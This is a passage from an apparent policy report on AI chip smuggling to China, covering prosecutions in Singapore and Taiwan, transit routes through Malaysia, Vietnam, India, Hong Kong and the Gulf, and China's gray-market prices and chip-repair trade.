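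Sales to a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever the servers were, so if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, prosecutors would not have to show that any chips had left Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade through public records, found a network of ultimate owners for Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations were entirely outside China, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The public evidence does not show who is right.

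Alibaba's money makes the question harder to answer. A person familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and taken a claim on some of their assets in return. The person said such prepayments were common. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex. A lender with a claim on a business does not own it, but has considerable influence over what happens to the servers if the business fails.

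CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that BIS added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November, including Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. BIS needs to find only a significant risk to list a firm, so the listing does not establish that any of them diverted chips. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion erroneous, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to contest the listing. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025.

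### Singapore prosecutes the lie to the seller

Singapore takes part in multilateral export controls but does not enforce those that another country imposes unilaterally. Sending an Nvidia server to China in violation of American rules is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but prosecutors there have based their cases on a related crime, lying to the company that sells the server.

The police searched 22 locations on 26 February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. K Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, said that no foreign government had asked for the investigation (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*). By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, but no convictions had been reported.

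| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud, from February 2025; fraudulent trading, July 2026 |
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia group | Fraud, from February 2025; money laundering, July 2026 |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia group | Fraud, from February 2025; money laundering, July 2026 |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | Fraud, from April 2026; money laundering, July 2026 |
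| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi; chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 charges of acquiring criminal proceeds, November 2026 |
| Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Buyers of servers | False representation, July 2026 |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Buyers from Aperia | Acquiring criminal proceeds, November 2026 |

Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers it bought and lease them to other companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports these allegations and that the police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

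The latest charges allege that Superphi and NJ Global Financial then bought 917 of the Aperia servers in 41 transactions, for more than $100 million in total, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. That is about $110,000 a server, less than half the price of a machine with eight H100s. The shipments probably included cheaper models, and the authorities do not claim that every server held Nvidia chips.

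Fraud charges suit a country that will not enforce American export controls, but they are hard to prove without foreign help. Proving that a buyer falsely promised to keep the servers requires showing where they went, which in these cases was Malaysia. The supplier's correspondence is also important. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that Supermicro provided "limited cooperation". The police and the Attorney-General's Chambers raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025, and the police have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025, with little result.

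The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that when the newspaper asked the Justice Department about this, the department only pointed to the Supermicro indictment. American prosecutors were preparing their own case over Supermicro servers during many of those months, which may explain why they shared so little.

Singapore also had little information from the United States. Its police and customs opened their investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025, and the ministry says it learned of American interest in the company only when BIS inspectors arrived on 24 June. By then, BIS had been looking into Megaspeed for at least six months. The police interviewed Alice Huang on the day the inspectors arrived and kept her passport.

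In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. They returned the passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. They also gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role at the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The ministry said that it had not investigated her for espionage. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

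The two sets of cases share a method and may also be linked through Li Ming. The Wall Street Journal's sources say that he took part in Megaspeed's major decisions, although the Singapore charges against him do not name the company. His lawyers declined to comment.

### Malaysia controls the exit

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or send through its territory high-performance AI chips of American origin. It acted under pressure from Washington, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The rule took effect two months after Megaspeed's buying rush, so any of those chips that had already left the country needed no Malaysian permit.

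A permit system also depends on exporters describing their cargo honestly. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the shipping documents explicitly mentioned. Both its count and the permit system would miss chips declared as "computer parts" unless a customs officer inspected the shipment.

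Malaysian customs also cannot check departures against arrivals. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December 2026. He had asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers in the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The Speedmatrix case shows how little power existing law gave ministers. On 10 November Johari said that the company was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said he could not see which law would let him investigate a firm that bought GPUs for its own use in a data center. On 13 November his ministry said that it had not cleared Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether any of the company's chips had been re-exported. By 24 November Johari was referring questions about a police investigation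 to the home minister (The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026)).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had received no formal request on the matter from Singapore or the United States. Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information about the servers sent to Malaysia. Both statements can be true if Singapore's request was informal or concerned only the Aperia servers, but either way Singapore and Malaysia had not compared records on Megaspeed.

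The government plans a law, which it expects to put to parliament in 2027, to make data centers disclose their location, operators, electricity use and how many GPUs under US export controls they import. Operators will also pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use, which would make it expensive to keep an empty data hall for show.

Power readings can reveal that a large number of chips are missing. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so running 136,000 such chips would take about 100 megawatts or more, excluding other equipment. That is roughly 7% of Malaysia's estimated capacity. A site that claimed to have half of them but drew a tenth of the power would look suspicious. Smaller diversions would be indistinguishable from normal variation in power use, because chips rarely draw their rated power and buildings use different amounts for cooling. Tom's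 Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that only physical audits or tracking of individual processors would be reliable. Johari has not said whether operators will have to report serial numbers or admit inspectors.

Malaysia has an economic reason to be cautious about restricting data centers. Data-center and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia has still promised to tell data centers not to house or serve the newly blacklisted firms. This goes beyond the permit rule and gives the US list practical force in Malaysia, although the list is not Malaysian law.

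## Transit through Taiwan, India, Hong Kong and the Gulf

Malaysia's permit rule does not stop smugglers from diverting servers before they reach Malaysia. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips and assemble many of the servers, and prosecutors there say a group of insiders sent servers from Taiwan to China.

### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over the sale of Supermicro servers to Chinese buyers. The servers contain Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that Chinese companies cannot lawfully import. One defendant, a manager surnamed Chang at Nvidia's Taiwan office, is the first Nvidia employee known to face prosecution over chip diversion, according to *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. No court has ruled on the charges, so the account below is the prosecutors'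 version.

Supermicro sells B300 servers only to companies on an Nvidia whitelist, which must document who will use the machines and may not resell them. If an order exceeds eight servers, staff from Supermicro and Nvidia must inspect the site. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes how the defendants allegedly got past these checks. Two men surnamed Chen ran a server seller called Flying Tiger Technology, which joined the whitelist. Prosecutors have not disclosed how. According to 張's *輝達高階主管涉案*, the two men also set up a company in Japan as a transit point. Flying Tiger then ordered 130 servers and said it would install them in space rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-center operator.

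The space had neither the electricity nor the bandwidth for 130 servers. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the order needed nearly 2 megawatts before cooling. Flying Tiger also had no lease for that much space and presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead. Nvidia and Supermicro staff inspected the site on 10 September 2025. Chang allegedly knew about the quotation and the power shortage, hid both from the inspectors and asked Nvidia to approve the deal before the review finished, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors call the colleagues he brought along "unsuspecting".

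Flying Tiger only had to show inspectors a room because they came before any server had arrived, whereas Company-1, the buyer in the American Supermicro case, allegedly needed thousands of replica servers because its auditors came after delivery.

Supermicro delivered the servers in lots of 2, 64 and 64. Flying Tiger's first customer could not pay, and Lu, chief executive of the Supermicro distributor Albatron, allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, eight went to the mainland through Japan and Hong Kong, and the other 56 never left Taiwan.

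The 74 servers that arrived would hold about 590 chips, a small number compared with Company-1's purchases, but they were very profitable. TNW has reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million, close to double the American price. Prosecutors say the owner of Flying Tiger received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds, or about $286,000 a server.

The scheme failed over the last 56 servers, which were supposed to go to Japan. Customs officials required a permit for strategic high-tech goods, and Yu, who headed a customs-clearance firm, exposed the scheme by putting made-up information in the application. UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤* reports that the coast guard had also come across the trade during a drug-smuggling investigation. On 21 May 2026 prosecutors asked a court to detain Yu and two others in Taiwan's first crackdown on chip smuggling, according to Taipei Times'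 *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026).

| Person | Role | Status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Charged with breach of trust and forgery; denies the charges |
| Lin | Sales manager, Supermicro Taiwan | Same charges, plus aggravated breach of trust |
| Wang | Sales manager, Supermicro Taiwan | Charged with breach of trust and forgery |
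| Lu | Chief executive, Albatron | Same charges, plus aggravated breach of trust |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Charged with breach of trust and forgery; denies the charges |
| Yu | Head of Chance See International, a customs-clearance firm | Charged with breach of trust and forgery |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Charged with breach of trust and forgery |
| Chen | President, Flying Tiger | Charged with breach of trust and forgery |
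| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Charged only with aggravated breach of trust, over false invoices |
| Chen | Owner, Flying Tiger | Wanted; not among the nine |

The court held preparatory hearings in October and November 2026. Chang said the prosecutors had misunderstood his job and that such decisions were not his alone. Tsai compared Chief Telecom to a landlord and said customers in the industry often move their servers. Prosecutors replied that Chang had also hidden that Flying Tiger lacked money and that mainland companies were paying for the servers. If they prove he knew about the payments, he will find it harder to argue that he merely followed procedure.

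Nvidia says it found no sign that Chang knew of the diversion, and its representatives told Taiwanese political officials that he should not be under investigation. The officials answered that they had no role in the case. Supermicro says its two accused staff are former employees and that its cooperation with the authorities led to their arrest. Prosecutors have not accused either company. Jacobs reports in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling* that Taiwanese officials said in May their investigation was not directly connected to the American one.

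### What Taiwanese law punishes

None of the nine is charged with exporting AI chips to China, because that is not a crime in Taiwan. Breaking American export rules is not a crime there either, though Taiwan's trade officials tell companies to follow them as well as Taiwan's own rules, and to declare the true user. They repeated this after the May arrests (曾, 2026, *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*).

Part of the reason is that many governments base their control lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which omit advanced AI chips. The group's member states decide by consensus which civilian goods with military uses to control, and TNW reports that Russia, a member, vetoed adding the chips. The European Union's list therefore omits them too.

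Keelung's prosecutors had to base their charges on the deception. Breach of trust applies to people who harm someone whose affairs they manage, and forgery covers the false papers. Like Singapore's fraud charges, both require that someone was wronged or deceived. In Chang's case that is presumably Nvidia, which says he did nothing wrong. A trader who obtained servers without lying to anyone and then sold them to a buyer in Shenzhen might have committed no crime in Taiwan.

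Taiwan's economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He did not say when. Sending them to China without permission would then violate the Foreign Trade Act. Taiwan made the commitment in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, the part of the EAR that covers foreign goods made with American technology.

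The Act already makes it a crime to send strategic high-tech goods to a restricted area without permission, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million, according to the Taiwanese Presidential Office's *貿易法增訂第十七條之一條文* (2019). Companies face the same maximum fine, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* converts to about $92,500, less than a third of what Flying Tiger's owner allegedly made on each server. Prosecutors are already seeking five years for four of the nine, so the change would not lengthen sentences much. It would mainly spare prosecutors from proving that a seller was deceived.

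It is unclear why customs could demand a strategic-goods permit for the 56 servers if AI servers are not yet on the list. The servers may have needed one for another reason, such as their encryption functions. The permit application exposed the scheme, which the site inspection had missed.

### Vietnam and India

Evidence about Vietnam and India comes mainly from trade records. Companies prepare these records for customs, and data firms resell them. The records miss any chips declared as something else.

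C4ADS traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. If all the goods were H100s at $25,000 apiece, the shipments held fewer than 540 chips, less than a thousandth of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipments are good evidence that the routes exist, but they show little about how much the routes carry. India's share may be small, since the total covers all three countries.

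Some of the Vietnamese shipments can be traced to a recipient. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the public-records investigation group All Eyes on Wagner, identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. In July and October 2024 the firm Etron Vietnam sent 24 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. A trade association's listing links Etron Vietnam to the website of a Chinese company, Etron Global, which suggests but does not prove common ownership. If Etron Vietnam has a Chinese parent, it needed an American licence even to buy the chips.

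Vietnam appears to get some of its controlled AI chips through Taiwan. All Eyes on Wagner found that A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch had reached Vietnam this way. C4ADS, working with The New York Times, found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. A licensed or otherwise lawful purchase could look the same in the import records.

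The largest reported flow of AI servers out of India went to Russia. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported from trade records that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. That is $270,000 a server, which fits the price of a machine with eight H100s and is far too high for an ordinary office server. The declared value supports the report but doesn't show which chips the servers contained. The claim is Bloomberg's reading of customs data, not a court finding. If it is correct, this one company sent Russia servers worth more than 20 times the value that C4ADS traced to China through three countries.

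India's government says it does not recognise sanctions that a country imposes without the United Nations. Exporting the servers to Russia could therefore break American law without breaking Indian law, much as in Singapore. The November 2026 BIS rule did not add India or Taiwan to the countries whose buyers need licences.

### Hong Kong

Until 2020, American export rules treated Hong Kong as a separate destination from mainland China, and exporters could send some goods there without the licence they needed for the mainland. After Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, BIS removed Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020. The first AI chip controls came almost two years later, so they covered Hong Kong from the start.

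Exporters need a licence to ship the chips to Hong Kong, just as they do for Shenzhen, so a Hong Kong address is useless as cover when buying from an American seller. Hong Kong is useful to smugglers near the end of the route, once the seller can no longer track the chips, because it is a free port that shares a land border with Shenzhen and companies can be registered there quickly.

Several of the documented routes pass through another country before reaching Hong Kong. The eight servers in the Keelung case went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and the Vietnamese A100s went to a Hong Kong company. The best-proven example is Alan Hsu, the Texas front-company owner who pleaded guilty and whose first chips went through Singapore to Hong Kong. The Wire China reports that he bought them from the computer maker Lenovo and told its compliance team that the user was in the United States, when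 the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Singapore was an acceptable destination to put on the export papers, which Hong Kong would not have been.

Hong Kong's government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries, so American investigators cannot expect its customs service to seize chips just because BIS forbids their export.

### The Gulf and Turkey

Concern about the Gulf states is mostly about diversion that might happen. The Keelung prosecutors, C4ADS and All Eyes on Wagner describe no routes through the Gulf. The most direct claim of diversion came in January 2025, when an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling to China had been tracked out of Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The claim is plausible, but the source gave no shipment, company or quantity that others could check.

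The United States extended its chip restrictions to Middle Eastern countries in October 2023, as Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* notes. American officials worried particularly about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with Chinese business ties. They feared, in part, that China would gain access to computing power or technology inside a Gulf data center without smuggling any chips. G42 promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

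The Trump administration then approved large conditional sales. When it announced plans for a huge data-center campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to prevent diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. The announcement described these requirements only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

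These sales are in one respect easier to police than the Southeast Asian trade, because there are few buyers, each is backed by a government, and a company that lost track of thousands of chips would put its next licence at risk. But a government that owns the buyer may be less interested in investigating it, and Washington has diplomatic reasons not to press for an investigation.

The November 2026 rule keeps the Emirates under a licence requirement but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This favours large, known buyers, while a newly founded trading firm in Dubai must still apply for a licence.

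Turkey's reputation as a transit country comes mainly from ordinary electronics bound for Russia, and there is no comparable public evidence of AI chips passing through it. The November rule's new country requirements do not cover Turkey or Saudi Arabia, but BIS can designate more destinations, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In the rule, Commerce also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. That threat gives governments a reason to investigate even where their own laws do not forbid the trade.

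## The market for restricted chips inside China

Smugglers can sell chips openly in mainland China. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that Chinese law does not forbid buying, selling or repairing the Nvidia processors that Washington restricts. American rules still cover these sales, but American agents cannot arrest dealers in Shenzhen. Dealers there advertise, quote prices and talk to reporters, though many ask not to be named.

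### From the border to the buyer

Importers bring servers or loose chips into the mainland and sell them to distributors, who look for final buyers. Brokers match buyers with sellers and need not own any stock. One dealer may do all these jobs.

A Washington Post reporter visited Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, in November 2026, and a seller named Wu made a few calls and quoted about $3 million for a server with eight B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Wu said his goods came from Hong Kong but apparently did not know where they had been before that, so a dealer like him could tell investigators little about the smugglers.

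Some dealers sell loose cards, which a buyer or a local assembler has to fit into a server, and others sell complete servers. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, reported in July 2025 that vendors were using TikTok and the social network RedNote to promote servers with preinstalled software, and were offering testing and after-sales service.

China also has large server makers of its own. In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, Swanson and Fu describe one that Chinese executives created to get around American restrictions. By August 2024 it was among the country's biggest makers of AI servers and a partner of Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft.

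### What the investigations counted

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors that openly advertised what they said were Nvidia's restricted chips, and spoke to 25 of them. Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, according to Semafor's *China’s underground AI chip market* (2024), and some sellers offered servers with eight high-end chips for around $300,000. Many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month, too few for a large internet company but enough for a start-up or a research institute. The smallest supplier was a student who earned $600 for a job that Epoch AI counts as six chips.

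The New York Times published an investigation a month later, based on interviews with more than 85 officials, executives and analysts and visits to companies in three Chinese cities. Its reporters found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor promised delivery in two weeks, and another said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A third said he had shipped servers with more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland for $103 million. He showed the reporters photographs and a message to his supplier, which makes his account more credible than a store's claim to have stock.

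The Information, a technology news site, described two larger brokers the same month. One, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation because the order was so large, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled. The other, Mike, sold 4,800 chips for $230 million.

These three deals all work out to about $50,000 a chip, which suggests a going rate in 2024. The servers the Journal reported on cost about $37,500 a chip, so either they contained cheaper models or large buyers paid more because their orders were harder to fill.

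The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces for its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for cards about 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total as of December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may also advertise the same servers, since dealers like Wu quote for stock that other people hold.

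Some of the advertised stock may not exist. The Washington Post's reporters saw smaller Nvidia cards in Huaqiangbei but could not confirm that any B300 servers were available, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Sellers keep their goods in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only after the buyer prepays, according to The Insider's *WP*. People in the trade warned the New York Post that many online sellers could be middlemen or scammers. Estimates of total smuggling volume based on the number of vendors need to account for these uncertainties.

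### Prices and the H20 ban

In May 2025, the month after Washington restricted the H20, several Chinese distributors from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces began selling the much faster B200 to companies that supply data centers. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of sales in about three months, based on contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Reuters could not verify the report.

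The largest reseller the newspaper named was Gate of the Era, an Anhui company that reportedly sold almost $400 million of B200 servers. It has links to China Century, a Shanghai company, according to Swarajya, an Indian magazine. Summaries of the investigation give prices of 3 million to 3.95 million yuan ($420,000 to $552,000) for a server with eight B200s. At those prices, Gate of the Era would have sold roughly 700 to 950 servers.

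The H20 ban probably explains only part of this surge. Gate of the Era's founders set it up in February, when traders already expected the ban. Nvidia had also begun shipping more B200s outside China that year, and buyers in Southeast Asia were rushing to order before the AI Diffusion Rule planned for May.

The smuggled servers were also cheap for their computing power. A B200 server has about as much as 20 H100s, so its buyer paid $21,000 to $28,000 per H100 equivalent. That was roughly a third or less of what China had paid for the same computing power through legal H20s. An H20 server cost more than 1 million yuan, or about $139,000, in July 2025.

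Gray-market demand seemed to ease when Washington lifted the ban that month, but Epoch AI could not tell whether buyers went back to smuggled chips after Beijing restricted H20 imports.

Prices for the B300, the faster Blackwell successor to the B200, changed much more in 2026. The table combines prices from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, with prices from other reports. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but the prices it attributes to newspapers are consistent with those in the other reports. The early November figure comes from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

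| Date | Price in China of a server with eight B300s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $0.6 million) | Reuters, via Freedom Bunker |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | Reuters, via Freedom Bunker |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | Financial Times, via Freedom Bunker |
| September 2026 | $2 million | Washington Post, via The Insider |
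| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | Washington Post, via Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | South China Morning Post, via Freedom Bunker |

These are mostly asking prices, so buyers may have paid less. The markup also depends on which American price is used. Third-party listings in the United States range from $770,000 to $1.2 million, which makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 4 times as high. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, puts the American price at $500,000 to $600,000, which makes the Chinese price five to six times as high. By his estimate, the late-2025 price in China included almost no markup, so B300s may have been plentiful there at the time.

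Sellers told The Washington Post that tighter American controls had raised prices. BIS published its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, but the price had already reached $2.8 million a week earlier. By then, Nvidia had started to limit how much capacity its overseas partners could rent to Chinese customers. Some of those customers probably turned to the gray market before the government acted.

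The rule has also put more B300s up for sale outside China. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that the chip reseller GPU Mart attributes a surge in B300 sales to the rule. Data-center operators in Southeast Asia are selling servers to reduce their exposure. Used servers attract smugglers because the manufacturer may never learn of the resale and so would have no reason to inspect the new owner.

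Few of these servers seem to have reached China by early December. One Shenzhen reseller said B300s had long been out of stock to buy or rent, leaving the H200, H100 and old A100 as the best choices. A trader predicted in late November that supplies in China would run out within two or three months, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

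The market has tightened since 2024, as a comparison with US rental prices shows. That year, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Many of those A100s may have been imported lawfully before the 2022 controls. By December 2026, the $3 million a Chinese buyer paid for a B300 server would have covered about six years of renting a similar one around the clock in the United States.

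### Who buys the chips

Public institutions are the easiest buyers to identify because they publish tenders. C4ADS helped The New York Times identify 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips by August 2024. The United States had accused some of these organisations of helping the Chinese military. C4ADS later found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were part of multimillion-dollar contracts, and the suppliers lacked credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

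Fifty-six chips would fill only seven servers, but C4ADS again counted only chips named in the documents, and private companies do not have to publish their purchases. The average price of about $30,000 a chip is well below what brokers charged in 2024, perhaps because the institutions bought some older models.

In July 2025, Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings from western China and found far larger plans. Data centers in the region were due to receive more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The Decoder reports that the chips were H100s and H200s, which Chinese companies could not lawfully import at the time, and that about 70% of the capacity was planned for one complex near Yiwu, in Xinjiang. In one project, the energy company Nyocor planned to install 250 H100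 servers and lease them to Infinigence AI, which rents out computing power.

The documents did not explain how the developers would get the chips, so they show demand for the chips but don't establish possession. Two senior officials from the Biden administration told Bloomberg that they believed China had only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, according to *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*. That would be enough for one mid-sized data center. Their estimate was almost certainly too low by then, because Epoch AI calculates that the $1 billion of sales reported by the Financial Times amounted to about 24,000 chips in a single quarter.

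Evidence about specific AI developers is scarcer and more contested. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed. American prosecutors had not charged her as of late November 2026.

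Jason Cheng, a seller in Huaqiangbei, told The Washington Post that Russians and Iranians buy from him. If he is right, China is also a transit country for buyers the same American rules shut out.

### Warranties and repair

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Nvidia has responded to reports of smuggling by saying that data centers need its hardware, software and technical support, and that using restricted chips without them is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically".

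About a dozen small firms now repair restricted AI chips, fixing fans, circuit boards and memory faults and replacing broken parts. One Shenzhen company had repaired gaming processors for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test them under data-center conditions. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) a chip. A second firm, which used to rent out chips, could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price.

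People in the industry told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. A buyer who has paid double for an H100 can therefore expect to spend perhaps another tenth of its list price on repairs every few years. That is too little to make smuggled chips uneconomic. Nvidia's technical argument is stronger, particularly for companies that train models on thousands of chips at once, because a small workshop can do little about network or software faults.

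The size of the repair trade is also evidence that the officials' figure of 25,000 chips is too low. If each chip needs a repair every two to five years, that many chips would need 5,000 to 12,500 repairs a year, and the two Shenzhen firms alone could do up to 8,400. This is only a rough check, since the firms gave their capacity rather than how many chips they actually repair, and some of the A100s they repair probably entered China before the controls.

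### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

Chinese officials want companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. In August 2025 they were pressing firms, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg and Financial Times reports cited by Fortune (2025). Nvidia's lawful sales to China then stayed close to zero until it made small shipments in 2026 (Fadilpasic, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, 2026).

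The pressure seems to have worked best on the largest companies, which depend on official goodwill. By December 2026 China's internet giants were moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei, Enflame and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, according to Freedom Bunker, though American restrictions also left them with few Nvidia chips to buy. Many model developers still want Nvidia's chips because they wrote their programs for its CUDA software. Despite their government ties, the universities and institutes in the C4ADS study bought restricted chips during a period that ended five months after the reports of official pressure.

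Beijing's policy both reduces and increases demand for smuggled chips. Large companies that switch to Huawei no longer compete for smuggled servers. But Beijing is also holding back H20s and H200s, which are lawful chips that would otherwise compete with smuggled ones. The rise in B300 prices suggests that supply has fallen faster than demand, although Washington bans the B300 regardless of Beijing's policy.

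Wu told The Washington Post that his prices go up when Washington or Nvidia restricts supply. Beyond a certain point, however, he expects demand to become very low, which would hurt his business.

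## Measuring how many chips are smuggled

Dealers' prices rise when smuggled chips are scarce, but they do not show how many chips are in China. No government publishes a count. The public figures come from a few researchers who compare customs records, collect paperwork from individual shipments, or build statistical models from indictments and news reports. Their central estimates for 2024 and 2025 combined range from about 450,000 to 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with wide margins of error.

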